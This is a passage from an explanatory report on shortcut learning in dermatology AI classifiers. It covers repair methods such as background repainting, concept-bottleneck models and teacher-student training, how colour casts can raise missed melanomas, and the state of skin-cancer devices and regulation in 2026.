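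That result may not carry over fully to a probe. Networks with weights from ImageNet, which contains everyday photographs, were more sensitive to patches than networks trained on clean skin images. This suggests that training on clean images also changed how the networks responded to patches. A frozen encoder can't change this way, so if it represents a purple sticker partly like a blue-white veil, a probe trained on clean images will still react to the sticker.

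Clean images are also hard to get. Winkler and colleagues suggested that dermatologists avoid marking lesions or using rulers before taking photographs, but *Skin Deep Unlearning* argues that changing every dermatologist's habits is unrealistic and might make their work worse. Cropping out ink requires an experienced dermatologist to avoid cutting away useful information, and it can't remove ink on the lesion itself. Neither cropping nor a change of habits would remove a colour cast.

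### Repainting the skin around the lesion

Developers can also break the link by editing the training images. Attia and Mukherjee took 774 melanomas and 774 other lesions from HAM10000 and added a copy of each image that showed the same lesion on a different synthetic skin tone. They trained a full network on both the originals and the copies.

When the researchers put test lesions on six skin tones, the new network changed its label in 5.4% of image and tone combinations, compared with 19.8% for a network trained on the originals alone. On unaltered test images, the new network's accuracy was 83.6% and the original network's was 84.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also retrained both networks from five random starting points. Repainting the test backgrounds lowered accuracy by an average of 8.2 points for the original networks and 2.1 points for the new ones.

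Varying the skin tone seems to matter more than making it realistic. A network trained with random backgrounds that didn't imitate skin scored 81.6% on repainted test images, about the same as the 81.0% for realistic tones. An earlier version of the method, which filled the background with a single flat colour, scored only 56.4%. Attia and Mukherjee conclude that the flat colour had become a shortcut itself. Only the final version of their method treated both diagnoses alike, so the flat colour may have been more common with one diagnosis than the other.

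With a frozen encoder, developers would need to embed the repainted copies only once. They could do the same with copies that have a random tint over the whole photograph, which would address a red cast more directly than a new background would.

### Making the decision depend on named concepts

Yang and colleagues built the confounded splits for KnoBo, a classifier they designed to prevent a probe from using arbitrary directions in the embedding. KnoBo first scores an image on 150 medical concepts, such as whether the lesion looks waxy or has small blood vessels running over it, and then classifies the image using only those scores.

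Building it takes three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads medical articles retrieved from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and proposes concepts that could help with the diagnosis. Each new concept becomes a search term for more articles, until there are 150.
2. Another language model reads the reports that GPT-4V wrote for the encoder's training images and marks whether each concept is present. These labels train one logistic regression per concept on the WhyLesion-CLIP embeddings.
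3. A final linear layer learns from the diagnoses how much weight to give each concept. A language model has already decided which sign each weight should have.

If $g_c$ is the estimated probability that concept $c$ is present, the score for a diagnosis is $\sum_c W_c\,g_c$. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus a penalty for unexpected signs:

$$L_{\text{prior}} = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{c=1}^{150} \big|\tanh(W_c) - r_c\big|$$

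The expected sign $r_c$ is +1 or −1, and tanh maps each weight to a value between −1 and 1. If a concept should count towards the diagnosis ($r_c = +1$), a weight of 1 adds 0.24 to the sum and a weight of −1 adds 1.76.

The protection comes mainly from the order of training. The concept classifiers learn from images outside the confounded splits, so a link between hospital and diagnosis in those splits can't alter them. Only the final weights can adapt to it. The table compares KnoBo with other classifiers built on the same pretraining data, using average accuracy in per cent:

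| Classifier | Splits, same link | Splits, link reversed | Ordinary skin datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| KnoBo's concepts plus a direct path from the embedding | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |
| Encoder fine-tuned on the concepts, then a linear layer | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
| KnoBo | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

(KnoBo's five scores with the link reversed actually average 71.9%, so the published 70.5% seems to be a slip.)

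On the hospital split, where the probe fell from 100% to 27.1%, KnoBo fell only from 88.2% to 77.5%. Adding a direct path from the embedding to the output, alongside the concepts, fully restored the reliance on the shortcut (second row of the table), so concepts protect a classifier only if it cannot bypass them.

KnoBo loses 4.7 points of accuracy on ordinary skin datasets but only 0.7 points on chest X-rays. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of a large collection of skin images with real clinical reports. Based on the averages in the table, KnoBo would be more accurate than the probe once about a quarter of a clinic's images came from the reversed arrangement. That estimate applies to classifiers trained on these extreme splits, and the threshold would be higher for a probe trained on ordinary data.

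The medical literature contributed little to the skin results. Concepts that GPT-4 proposed without reading any articles averaged 78.4% across both conditions on the confounded splits, compared with 78.3% for the PubMed concepts. Removing the sign penalty also barely changed the overall skin score, but replacing the trained concept classifiers with simple similarities between images and text cut it from 78.2% to 73.4%.

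Concept classifiers can still rely on a shortcut. Each takes the same embedding as an ordinary probe, so the one for blood vessels may respond to a red cast from the lamp. The output would then list blood vessels as the reason for a decision that depended on the lighting. KnoBo still dropped from 80.7% to 58.8% on the body-site split.

### Changing the encoder

If the encoder's embeddings no longer contained background information, every probe trained on them would benefit. Zaazou and Thomas developed a method for this, background-invariant anchor pretraining, which relies on the roughly additive structure of embeddings described earlier. They average an object's embeddings over many random backgrounds, as in their test of additivity, to get an anchor. They then retrain the encoder so that the object's embedding matches the anchor whatever the background. The loss for each picture is 1 minus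 the cosine similarity between its embedding and the anchor.

A probe on the retrained CLIP encoder was 91.8% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background in Waterbirds, even though every training bird appeared on its matching background. To check whether training on so many composite pictures was enough by itself, the researchers trained another encoder to classify the same composites in the usual way, and a probe on that encoder reached 71.4%. On real photographs of vehicles, the method also helped with trucks and motorbikes, which were not among the objects used in pretraining.

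The practical requirements of Zaazou and Thomas's method look manageable, though they didn't test it on skin images. Fifty different objects worked nearly as well as about 5,000 if each appeared on enough backgrounds. Plain rectangles around the objects gave 82.5% on the worst combination, compared with 91.6% for exact outlines in the same test. HAM10000 already has expert outlines for its lesions.

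The method works only for shortcuts that occupy a separate part of the picture. It could reduce reliance on rulers, stickers beside the lesion or reddened surrounding skin, but not on a red cast over the whole photograph. It would also discard any useful information in the surrounding skin, such as sun damage.

An older approach, tested in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, can target any artefact that people can label. An extra classifier tries to detect the artefact from the network's features, while training changes the features to make it fail. The researchers first made the problem worse on purpose. They removed benign images with ink from the training data and duplicated the malignant ones 20 times, then did much the same with rulers. They tested the networks on Winkler and colleagues' 130 lesions:

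| Artefact | AUC without artefact | AUC with artefact | AUC with artefact after the best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.957 |
| Ruler | 0.999 | 0.831 | 0.958 |

Different versions of the method worked best for ink and for rulers. It also required artefact labels for 35,574 training images. People labelled the rulers by hand, while software found the ink and people checked the results.

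The same researchers tried to remove information about the camera, using image dimensions as a proxy for the type of instrument. This raised the AUC on ordinary clinical photographs from a Korean hospital's collection from 0.768 to 0.857 with one network, but the same version of the method lowered it from 0.704 to 0.617 with another. Developers therefore can't assume that a method that helps one network will help a different one.

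### Training with a teacher network

In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) train a teacher network on a clean 20% of the data. They then train a student network on the other 80%, which is contaminated, with an extra loss that penalises differences between the student's predictions and the teacher's at the output and at several intermediate layers.

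They tested this on ISIC 2017 images by adding either faint noise across the whole picture or a small square. In the training set, these marks matched the diagnosis 95% of the time. The table shows the gap in sensitivity between test images where the mark followed the training pattern and those where it went against that pattern. A gap of 0 is ideal, and a gap of 1 means the network detected every positive case in one group and none in the other.

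| Training method | Noise | Square in a fixed place | Square in a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on clean images | 0.409 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
| Ordinary, on marked images | 0.959 | 0.861 | 0.703 |
| Extra weight for the worst group (GroupDRO) | 0.967 | 0.800 | 0.477 |
| Mixing patches from different images (CutMix) | 0.922 | 0.311 | 0.134 |
| Teacher and student | 0.077 | 0.100 | 0.052 |

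The noise column is the most relevant to redness, because noise, like a colour cast, covers the whole picture. The teacher was the only remedy that worked against noise. Even the network trained on clean images had a gap of 0.409, so an artefact can disrupt a network that could not have learned it as a shortcut.

The marks were artificial, and the networks were small and fully trained. The positive class also combined melanoma with seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, so the result isn't specific to melanoma. The method is much less useful for a linear probe, which has no layers between the encoder and the output for a teacher to guide. A probe also needs fewer labelled images than a full network, so a developer could first try training it only on a clean subset, if one is available.

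### Shortcuts that survive a repair

Most of these methods, including balancing, projection and random shifts, work only if someone has already identified the shortcut, because they need a label or a direction for it. The shortcuts researchers find depend on how they search. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) compares ways of finding shortcuts in several kinds of medical data, including skin images and heart recordings. Some shortcuts, such as rulers, were easier to find by looking for unusual features inside the network, while others, such as differences in brightness, were easier to find by grouping inputs according to how the network had reached its output. An auditor who used only one of these search methods could repair one kind of shortcut and miss another. KnoBo and the teacher method don't need a named shortcut, but they depend on concept classifiers or training images that are free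 of the shortcut.

Removing one shortcut can also make another more important. Suppose the two-feature example includes a third feature, dark corners, which agrees with the diagnosis in 85% of the training pictures and is independent of the other two within each diagnosis. Logistic regression gives redness a weight of 2.20, dark corners 1.73 and the lesion sign 1.39. Any two of these weights add up to more than the third, so the classifier chooses the diagnosis that at least two features support. At a hospital where only the link between dark corners and the diagnosis is reversed, this classifier is right 75.9% of the time.

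After a perfect repair for redness, dark corners outweigh the lesion sign and decide every label alone. Accuracy at that hospital falls to 15%.

Repairing several shortcuts at once would avoid this, but it has been difficult. *Skin Deep Unlearning* reports that removing ink or rulers as well as camera information worked less well overall than removing camera information alone. Bissoto and colleagues had earlier tried to remove seven artefacts together and concluded that the method wasn't ready for the task.

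A repair can also look better than it is if researchers test it with the same kind of change they trained against. Attia and Mukherjee trained with repainted backgrounds, and repainting a background then changed the classifier's label almost three-quarters less often. But on 100 real images of darker skin from outside HAM10000, accuracy rose only from 64% to 66%, a difference of two images. Among the 63 that most resembled the training data, the AUC fell from 0.796 to 0.676. The set is too small to prove that the repair did harm, but the results show no sign of the improvement that the repainted images had suggested.

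The test of the repaired red probe is somewhat stronger because Dreyer and colleagues altered embeddings in training and pixels in testing, but both changes targeted the same red feature. A harder test would use images in which redness varies for other reasons, such as a warmer white balance, firmer or lighter pressure on the skin, or coming from a clinic that supplied no training images. It would also check whether the probe had started to rely more on rulers or dark corners.

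## What shortcuts mean for clinical reliability

The red-tint result is easier to judge as a number of patients. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 lesions, 50 of them melanomas, and classifies them with a probe that has the error rates Dreyer and colleagues measured. The table compares ordinary photographs with photographs in which the red value has doubled. It is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the study tested a research classifier, not a product, and doubling the red is a drastic change.

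| | Ordinary photographs | Reddened photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas missed, out of 50 | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms, out of 950 | 303 | 163 |
| Lesions flagged as melanoma | 343 | 193 |
| Share of flagged lesions that are melanoma | 11.7% | 15.5% |
| Share of unflagged lesions that are melanoma | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 68.7% | 81.7% |

As in the earlier PROVE-AI example, the number of missed melanomas doubles while overall accuracy rises, here by 13 points. At these error rates, adding red improves overall accuracy whenever melanomas make up less than about 42% of the lesions.

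The clinic's records would also look better, because doctors would biopsy fewer lesions and a larger share of the biopsies would find melanoma. The ten extra missed melanomas would not appear in those records, because an unflagged lesion reaches a pathologist only if a doctor overrules the classifier or the patient comes back later.

A clinic with very few surgeons might consider accepting ten more missed melanomas in exchange for 140 fewer false alarms. The problem is that nobody at this clinic chose that trade-off or would know that it had happened.

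### Why a fixed threshold makes colour matter

Developers normally choose the decision threshold once, using images from the equipment they have. If new equipment lowers every score, the effect on patients is the same as raising the threshold.

A more cautious threshold would not stop the added red from causing missed melanomas. If scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, as assumed earlier, a threshold low enough to catch 90% of melanomas would give the probe a specificity of about 52%. If the added red then shifted the scores as much as it did in the actual test, sensitivity would fall to about 75%, and the probe would miss 12 or 13 of 50 melanomas instead of 5.

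A Mayo Clinic study illustrates how close ordinary scores can be to a threshold. HealthDay's *AI Tool Trained on Dermoscopy Images Helps ID Skin Cancer* (2026) describes a test of the DEXI score, which comes from a model trained on more than 66,000 dermoscopic images. The researchers proposed a cut-off of 3.0, which flagged 74 of 79 malignant lesions and 40 of 160 benign ones. The average benign lesion scored 2.5, so equipment that raised every score by half a point would put the average benign lesion at the cut-off. Melanomas averaged 6.0, compared with 7.8 for other skin cancers, so a downward shift would probably push melanomas below the cut-off first. But the study included only 14 melanomas, and the researchers say the tool needs more validation.

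A hospital can't count on adjusting the threshold quickly. The US Food and Drug Administration's order on skin lesion devices, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), lists a changed threshold among the modifications that would probably require a new submission, unless the change follows a plan the agency has already cleared.

### Why a test at the same hospitals misses the problem

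If developers split one collection at random into training and test images, any link between redness and diagnosis will be about equally strong in both sets. The shortcut therefore also works on the test images and inflates the classifier's measured accuracy. Testing it on another 10,000 images from the same collection would only measure that inflated accuracy more precisely.

A classifier is better tested on images from a different source than its training data, provided the two sources don't overlap. Gröger and colleagues compared 29 public skin image collections and found several pairs with nearly identical contents, such as the ISIC 2017 challenge set and the Memorial Sloan Kettering archive. They warn that many validations described as external may actually be internal. They also found that PH2 and MED-NODE are unusually different from the other collections, which makes them more demanding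 tests.

A truly external test can reveal a drop in performance but not its cause. For example, networks trained in Vienna or Barcelona lost 0.10 to 0.18 in AUC when tested at the other hospital. Such a test can also miss the shortcut if the new hospital's photographs have similar colours to the training set, and the problem may then appear only when that hospital buys a new camera.

### Errors that affect a whole clinic or group

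When a classifier makes a mistake because a photograph is out of focus or a melanoma has an odd shape, a second picture or a second visit may correct it. Repeating the picture is less likely to correct mistakes caused by a shortcut, because they have a common cause. For example, if a lamp gives every picture a red cast and the classifier relies on that cast, a second picture taken under the same lamp will have it too.

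Pooled results can easily hide this kind of error. Suppose ten clinics each have the 1,000 lesions of the example above, but only one has the red cast. Sensitivity is 59.9% at that clinic and 80.5% at the other nine. The combined sensitivity is 78.4%, only 2.1 points below that of the nine unaffected clinics, even though the affected clinic misses about 40% of its melanomas.

The same applies to parts of the body, which strongly influenced the probe in Yang and colleagues' confounded splits. A clinic that examines mostly lesions on the face could therefore have a different error rate from one that examines mostly lesions on the legs, even if both use the same camera.

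A shortcut can also affect the same patient repeatedly. Someone whose skin is red from sun damage or rosacea will have reddish photographs at every clinic, so a second opinion from another clinic may not help if that clinic uses the same classifier.

Some groups are so rare in the available images that their error rates are hard to measure. Gröger and colleagues estimate that the two darkest skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale make up 5.8% of public images, compared with 43.8% of dermatology patients worldwide. Children make up 3.0% of the images and 31.2% of the patients. The image percentages are partly based on skin types and ages that linear probes predicted where they were missing from the records.

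### When a gap between groups is not a shortcut

Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of moles and 50% of eczema cases, whatever the patient's skin tone. It will be right 82% of the time in a group with 80% moles and 20% eczema, and 58% of the time in a group with the opposite mix. An audit would find a 24-point accuracy gap between the groups, although neither skin tone nor any artefact affects the classifier.

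Kunwor and colleagues tried to measure the effects of disease mix and skin tone separately, using the four frozen encoders described at the start. Their home test used HAM10000 and ISIC 2019, which cover eight diagnoses, nearly all of them growths. They studied skin tone with the Diverse Dermatology Images set, which covers three skin-tone groups in similar numbers with broadly comparable diagnoses. They studied disease mix with SCIN, a collection of 6,517 images from 3,061 patients. SCIN includes many skin tones but mostly shows conditions that cancer collections leave out, such as inflammation and infections.

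For each collection, they trained new logistic-regression probes on 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 30%. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. The last column gives the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy among the skin-tone groups, with its 95% interval.

| Encoder | Cancer images | SCIN, seven categories | Drop from cancer images to SCIN | Gap between skin-tone groups |
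|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on skin cancer images | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.28) |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.26) |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.20) |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.18 (0.05 to 0.31) |

The cancer-trained network lost 0.41 on the unfamiliar diseases, about three times its gap between skin tones. It did worst on the lightest skin, while DINOv3 did worst on the darkest, so the skin-tone gap had no consistent direction. Kunwor and colleagues conclude that disease mix mattered more than skin tone in these tests.

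That may well be right, but the two effects are hard to compare. The skin-tone test had only two classes, benign and malignant, so guessing would score 0.50, compared with 0.14 on SCIN. The type of image also changed along with the diseases, because SCIN consists of ordinary photographs and the cancer images are dermoscopic.

The skin-tone gaps could be mostly noise. The difference between the best and worst of three groups is never negative, so its interval will tend to stay above zero even if skin tone has no effect. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images. If a classifier's true accuracy were 65% in every group, with 66 images in each, the best and worst groups would differ by about 10 percentage points on average by chance. The results are compatible with almost no effect of skin tone and also with a fairly large one. Kunwor and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their study is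 too small for strong claims about direction.

The probes in the SCIN test learned from SCIN images, so they can't have failed because of weights carried over from the cancer collections. The cancer-trained network's embeddings contained little information about the new diseases. In the nearest-neighbour test mentioned at the start, the share of neighbours with the same condition was only 0.06 above chance for this network on SCIN, compared with 0.23 for DermLIP. On its own cancer images, the same network was 0.42 above chance. Rebalancing the training data can fix a shortcut, but it would do little for an encoder that doesn't capture the relevant signs.

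So a gap between groups is a good reason to look for a shortcut, but it does not show that one exists. The experiment that replaced the skin around 150 lesions is closer to the kind of test needed to show that, because it changed the skin tone while keeping the disease the same.

### Skin cancer devices in use in 2026

No skin cancer device on the market is publicly known to use a linear probe on a frozen encoder, and several don't analyse photographs, so the 20.6-point drop in the red-tint test can't be applied to any of them.

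| Device | What it analyses | Authorisation | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MelaFind | Images at several wavelengths | US, 2011 (discontinued) | By dermatologists |
| Nevisense | Electrical impedance of the skin | US, 2017 | By dermatologists |
| DermaSensor | Light scattered back from the lesion | US and EU | In primary care; in the EU also in dermatology |
| DERM | Dermoscopic photographs | EU, Class III | In skin cancer referral pathways, including the UK's |
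| DERM Zero | Ordinary smartphone photographs | EU, Class III | Through healthcare providers, without a clinician's review |
| SkinVision | Ordinary smartphone photographs | EU, Class IIa | By the public |

The US devices are good at catching cancers but raise many false alarms. Dermatology Times' *AI Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care* reports that Nevisense has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 34% for melanoma, and attributes MelaFind's withdrawal to a specificity of 10%. MedTech Dive reports that DermaSensor had a sensitivity of 96% for skin cancers in a trial led by the Mayo Clinic, compared with 83% for primary care physicians. The Hospitalist puts DermaSensor's overall specificity at 26.2% and notes that the FDA warned against using it as the sole basis for a diagnosis. HospiMedica's *Handheld AI Device for Point-of-Care Skin Lesion Assessment Receives CE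 Mark* reports that the device has since received European approval too.

As of March 2026, the FDA had not authorised any skin lesion app for use by the public. That month, SkinVision (2026) announced that the Mayo Clinic, which has a financial interest in the technology, would run the trial the company needs for US clearance. In December, ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) covered a study that found such apps may be unreliable.

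DERM is the device closest to the classifiers discussed so far, because it analyses dermoscopic photographs. Skin Analytics (2026), its British manufacturer, says that 24 hospitals in the UK's National Health Service use DERM, and that it has assessed more than 230,000 patients and performs one in nine urgent skin cancer assessments in England. In June 2026 the company presented DERM Zero, which needs no dermatoscope and can clear a lesion without a clinician's review. Skipping the review saves appointments but removes a doctor who might have noticed a melanoma the software missed.

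Researchers tested a version called DERM+ prospectively, recruiting patients first and then using the device on them. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) describes this multicentre study, led by a Skin Analytics researcher. All the patients had a lesion that doctors had already decided to biopsy, so pathologists could check every result. DERM+ detected 118 of 126 melanomas (93.7% sensitivity) and correctly cleared 117 of 479 benign lesions (24.4% specificity). Specificity would probably be higher on ordinary moles, because the benign lesions in the study had all looked suspicious enough to biopsy.

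These results come from one phone, the iPhone 11, with one lens, so they provide little evidence of how DERM+ would perform with a different camera. The software also rejected 82 of the 1,074 images as unsuitable. Such a check could protect patients if it caught strong colour casts, but a hospital would want to know whether it rejects some groups' photographs more often than others'.

*Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports a study in which a foundation model did better on clinical cases than less experienced clinicians but not as well as experts. Comparing overall performance doesn't show which image features the model relied on.

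### What regulators require

The FDA's 2026 order moved MelaFind, Nevisense and similar devices from its highest risk class to the middle one, effective 24 April. The manufacturer of a similar device now has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and meets a list of special controls. In 2022, most members of the agency's advisory panel disagreed that there was enough information to set such controls. The FDA reclassified the devices anyway but made the controls stricter.

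The device must detect at least 90% of lesions that are likely to spread, unless the manufacturer can justify a lower figure. Doctors who use it must be more accurate than doctors who don't. The manufacturer must report results by age, body site, skin type and other relevant risk factors, and describe the patients whose data it used to develop the algorithm. It must also collect data after the device goes on sale, unless the FDA decides the earlier evidence is sufficient.

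None of this is a paired artefact test. The subgroups are groups of patients, so a manufacturer could report results for every age and skin type without comparing reddish photographs with others, or lesions with and without ink.

Two of the other controls come closer. One requires tests of the software with specific image-acquisition hardware, and the other requires the device to give consistent results across operators and under "challenging use conditions". A manufacturer could meet both by photographing the same lesions with several cameras and lamps, which would be an excellent test for a colour shortcut. But the order lets the manufacturer choose the conditions, and it doesn't mention colour casts, ink or rulers.

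Developers can't avoid US device regulation by calling a melanoma classifier decision-support software. As Mondaq's *A Busy Day In The (CDRH) Neighborhood* explains, the exemption for such software excludes programs that analyse medical images, and the FDA's revised guidance of January 2026 keeps that condition.

European rules are more general. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation, as well as surveillance after a device goes on sale. The AI Act will add duties to examine training data for bias and to make high-risk systems robust, though its high-risk rules will not cover medical devices before August 2027. Neither law prescribes a test on the same lesion with and without an artefact. STARD-AI, a 2025 checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, can make it easier to spot that such a test is missing, but it doesn't oblige researchers to run one.

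A classifier can have regulatory approval and still rely on shortcuts. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* found that purple ink reduced the specificity of one network with European approval from 84.1% to 45.8%.

### Evidence a hospital could ask for

A hospital should ask for sensitivity and specificity for each site and camera, at the threshold it will use, with the number of melanomas behind each figure. If a site had 50 melanomas and the device caught 30, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 46% to 72%. That interval is wide, but it excludes the 80.5% in the example of the ten clinics. The hospital should also ask which image collections the developers used, in case a supposedly external site contributed to the training data.

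*Paired artefact tests.* The manufacturer may already have compared photographs of the same lesions taken with different equipment, or with and without ink and rulers. If not, the hospital could run a small test itself if the device displays a score and not just a label. The test needs no pathology results because it only measures whether the score changes. With 50 lesions and a standard deviation of 0.60 in the change, as in an earlier example, the margin of error for the average change is 0.17. Most of these lesions will be benign, so the hospital should add melanomas where it can, because melanoma scores fell somewhat more than the others in the red-tint test, by the same rough calculation as before.

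The hospital can check the device's threshold by running it on its own stored photographs of lesions whose diagnosis it already knows. These should include benign lesions that were never biopsied but that doctors have followed long enough to be confident about. Otherwise the check will cover only lesions that looked suspicious. If sensitivity is too low, the manufacturer may need regulatory clearance to change the threshold, so it is better to run the check before signing a contract.

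After a hospital changes cameras, the share of lesions that the device flags is a much faster signal of a problem than missed melanomas, which would take far too long to come to light. The first 100 lesions would include about 5 melanomas, and the shift in the illustration would raise the number missed from 1 to 2. The share flagged, however, fell from 34% to 19% in the illustration. If the true rate were still 34%, 19 or fewer flags in 100 lesions would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. A change in the mix of patients could also cause such a drop, so a hospital that sees one should photograph a few dozen lesions with both the old camera and the new one, which requires keeping the old camera.
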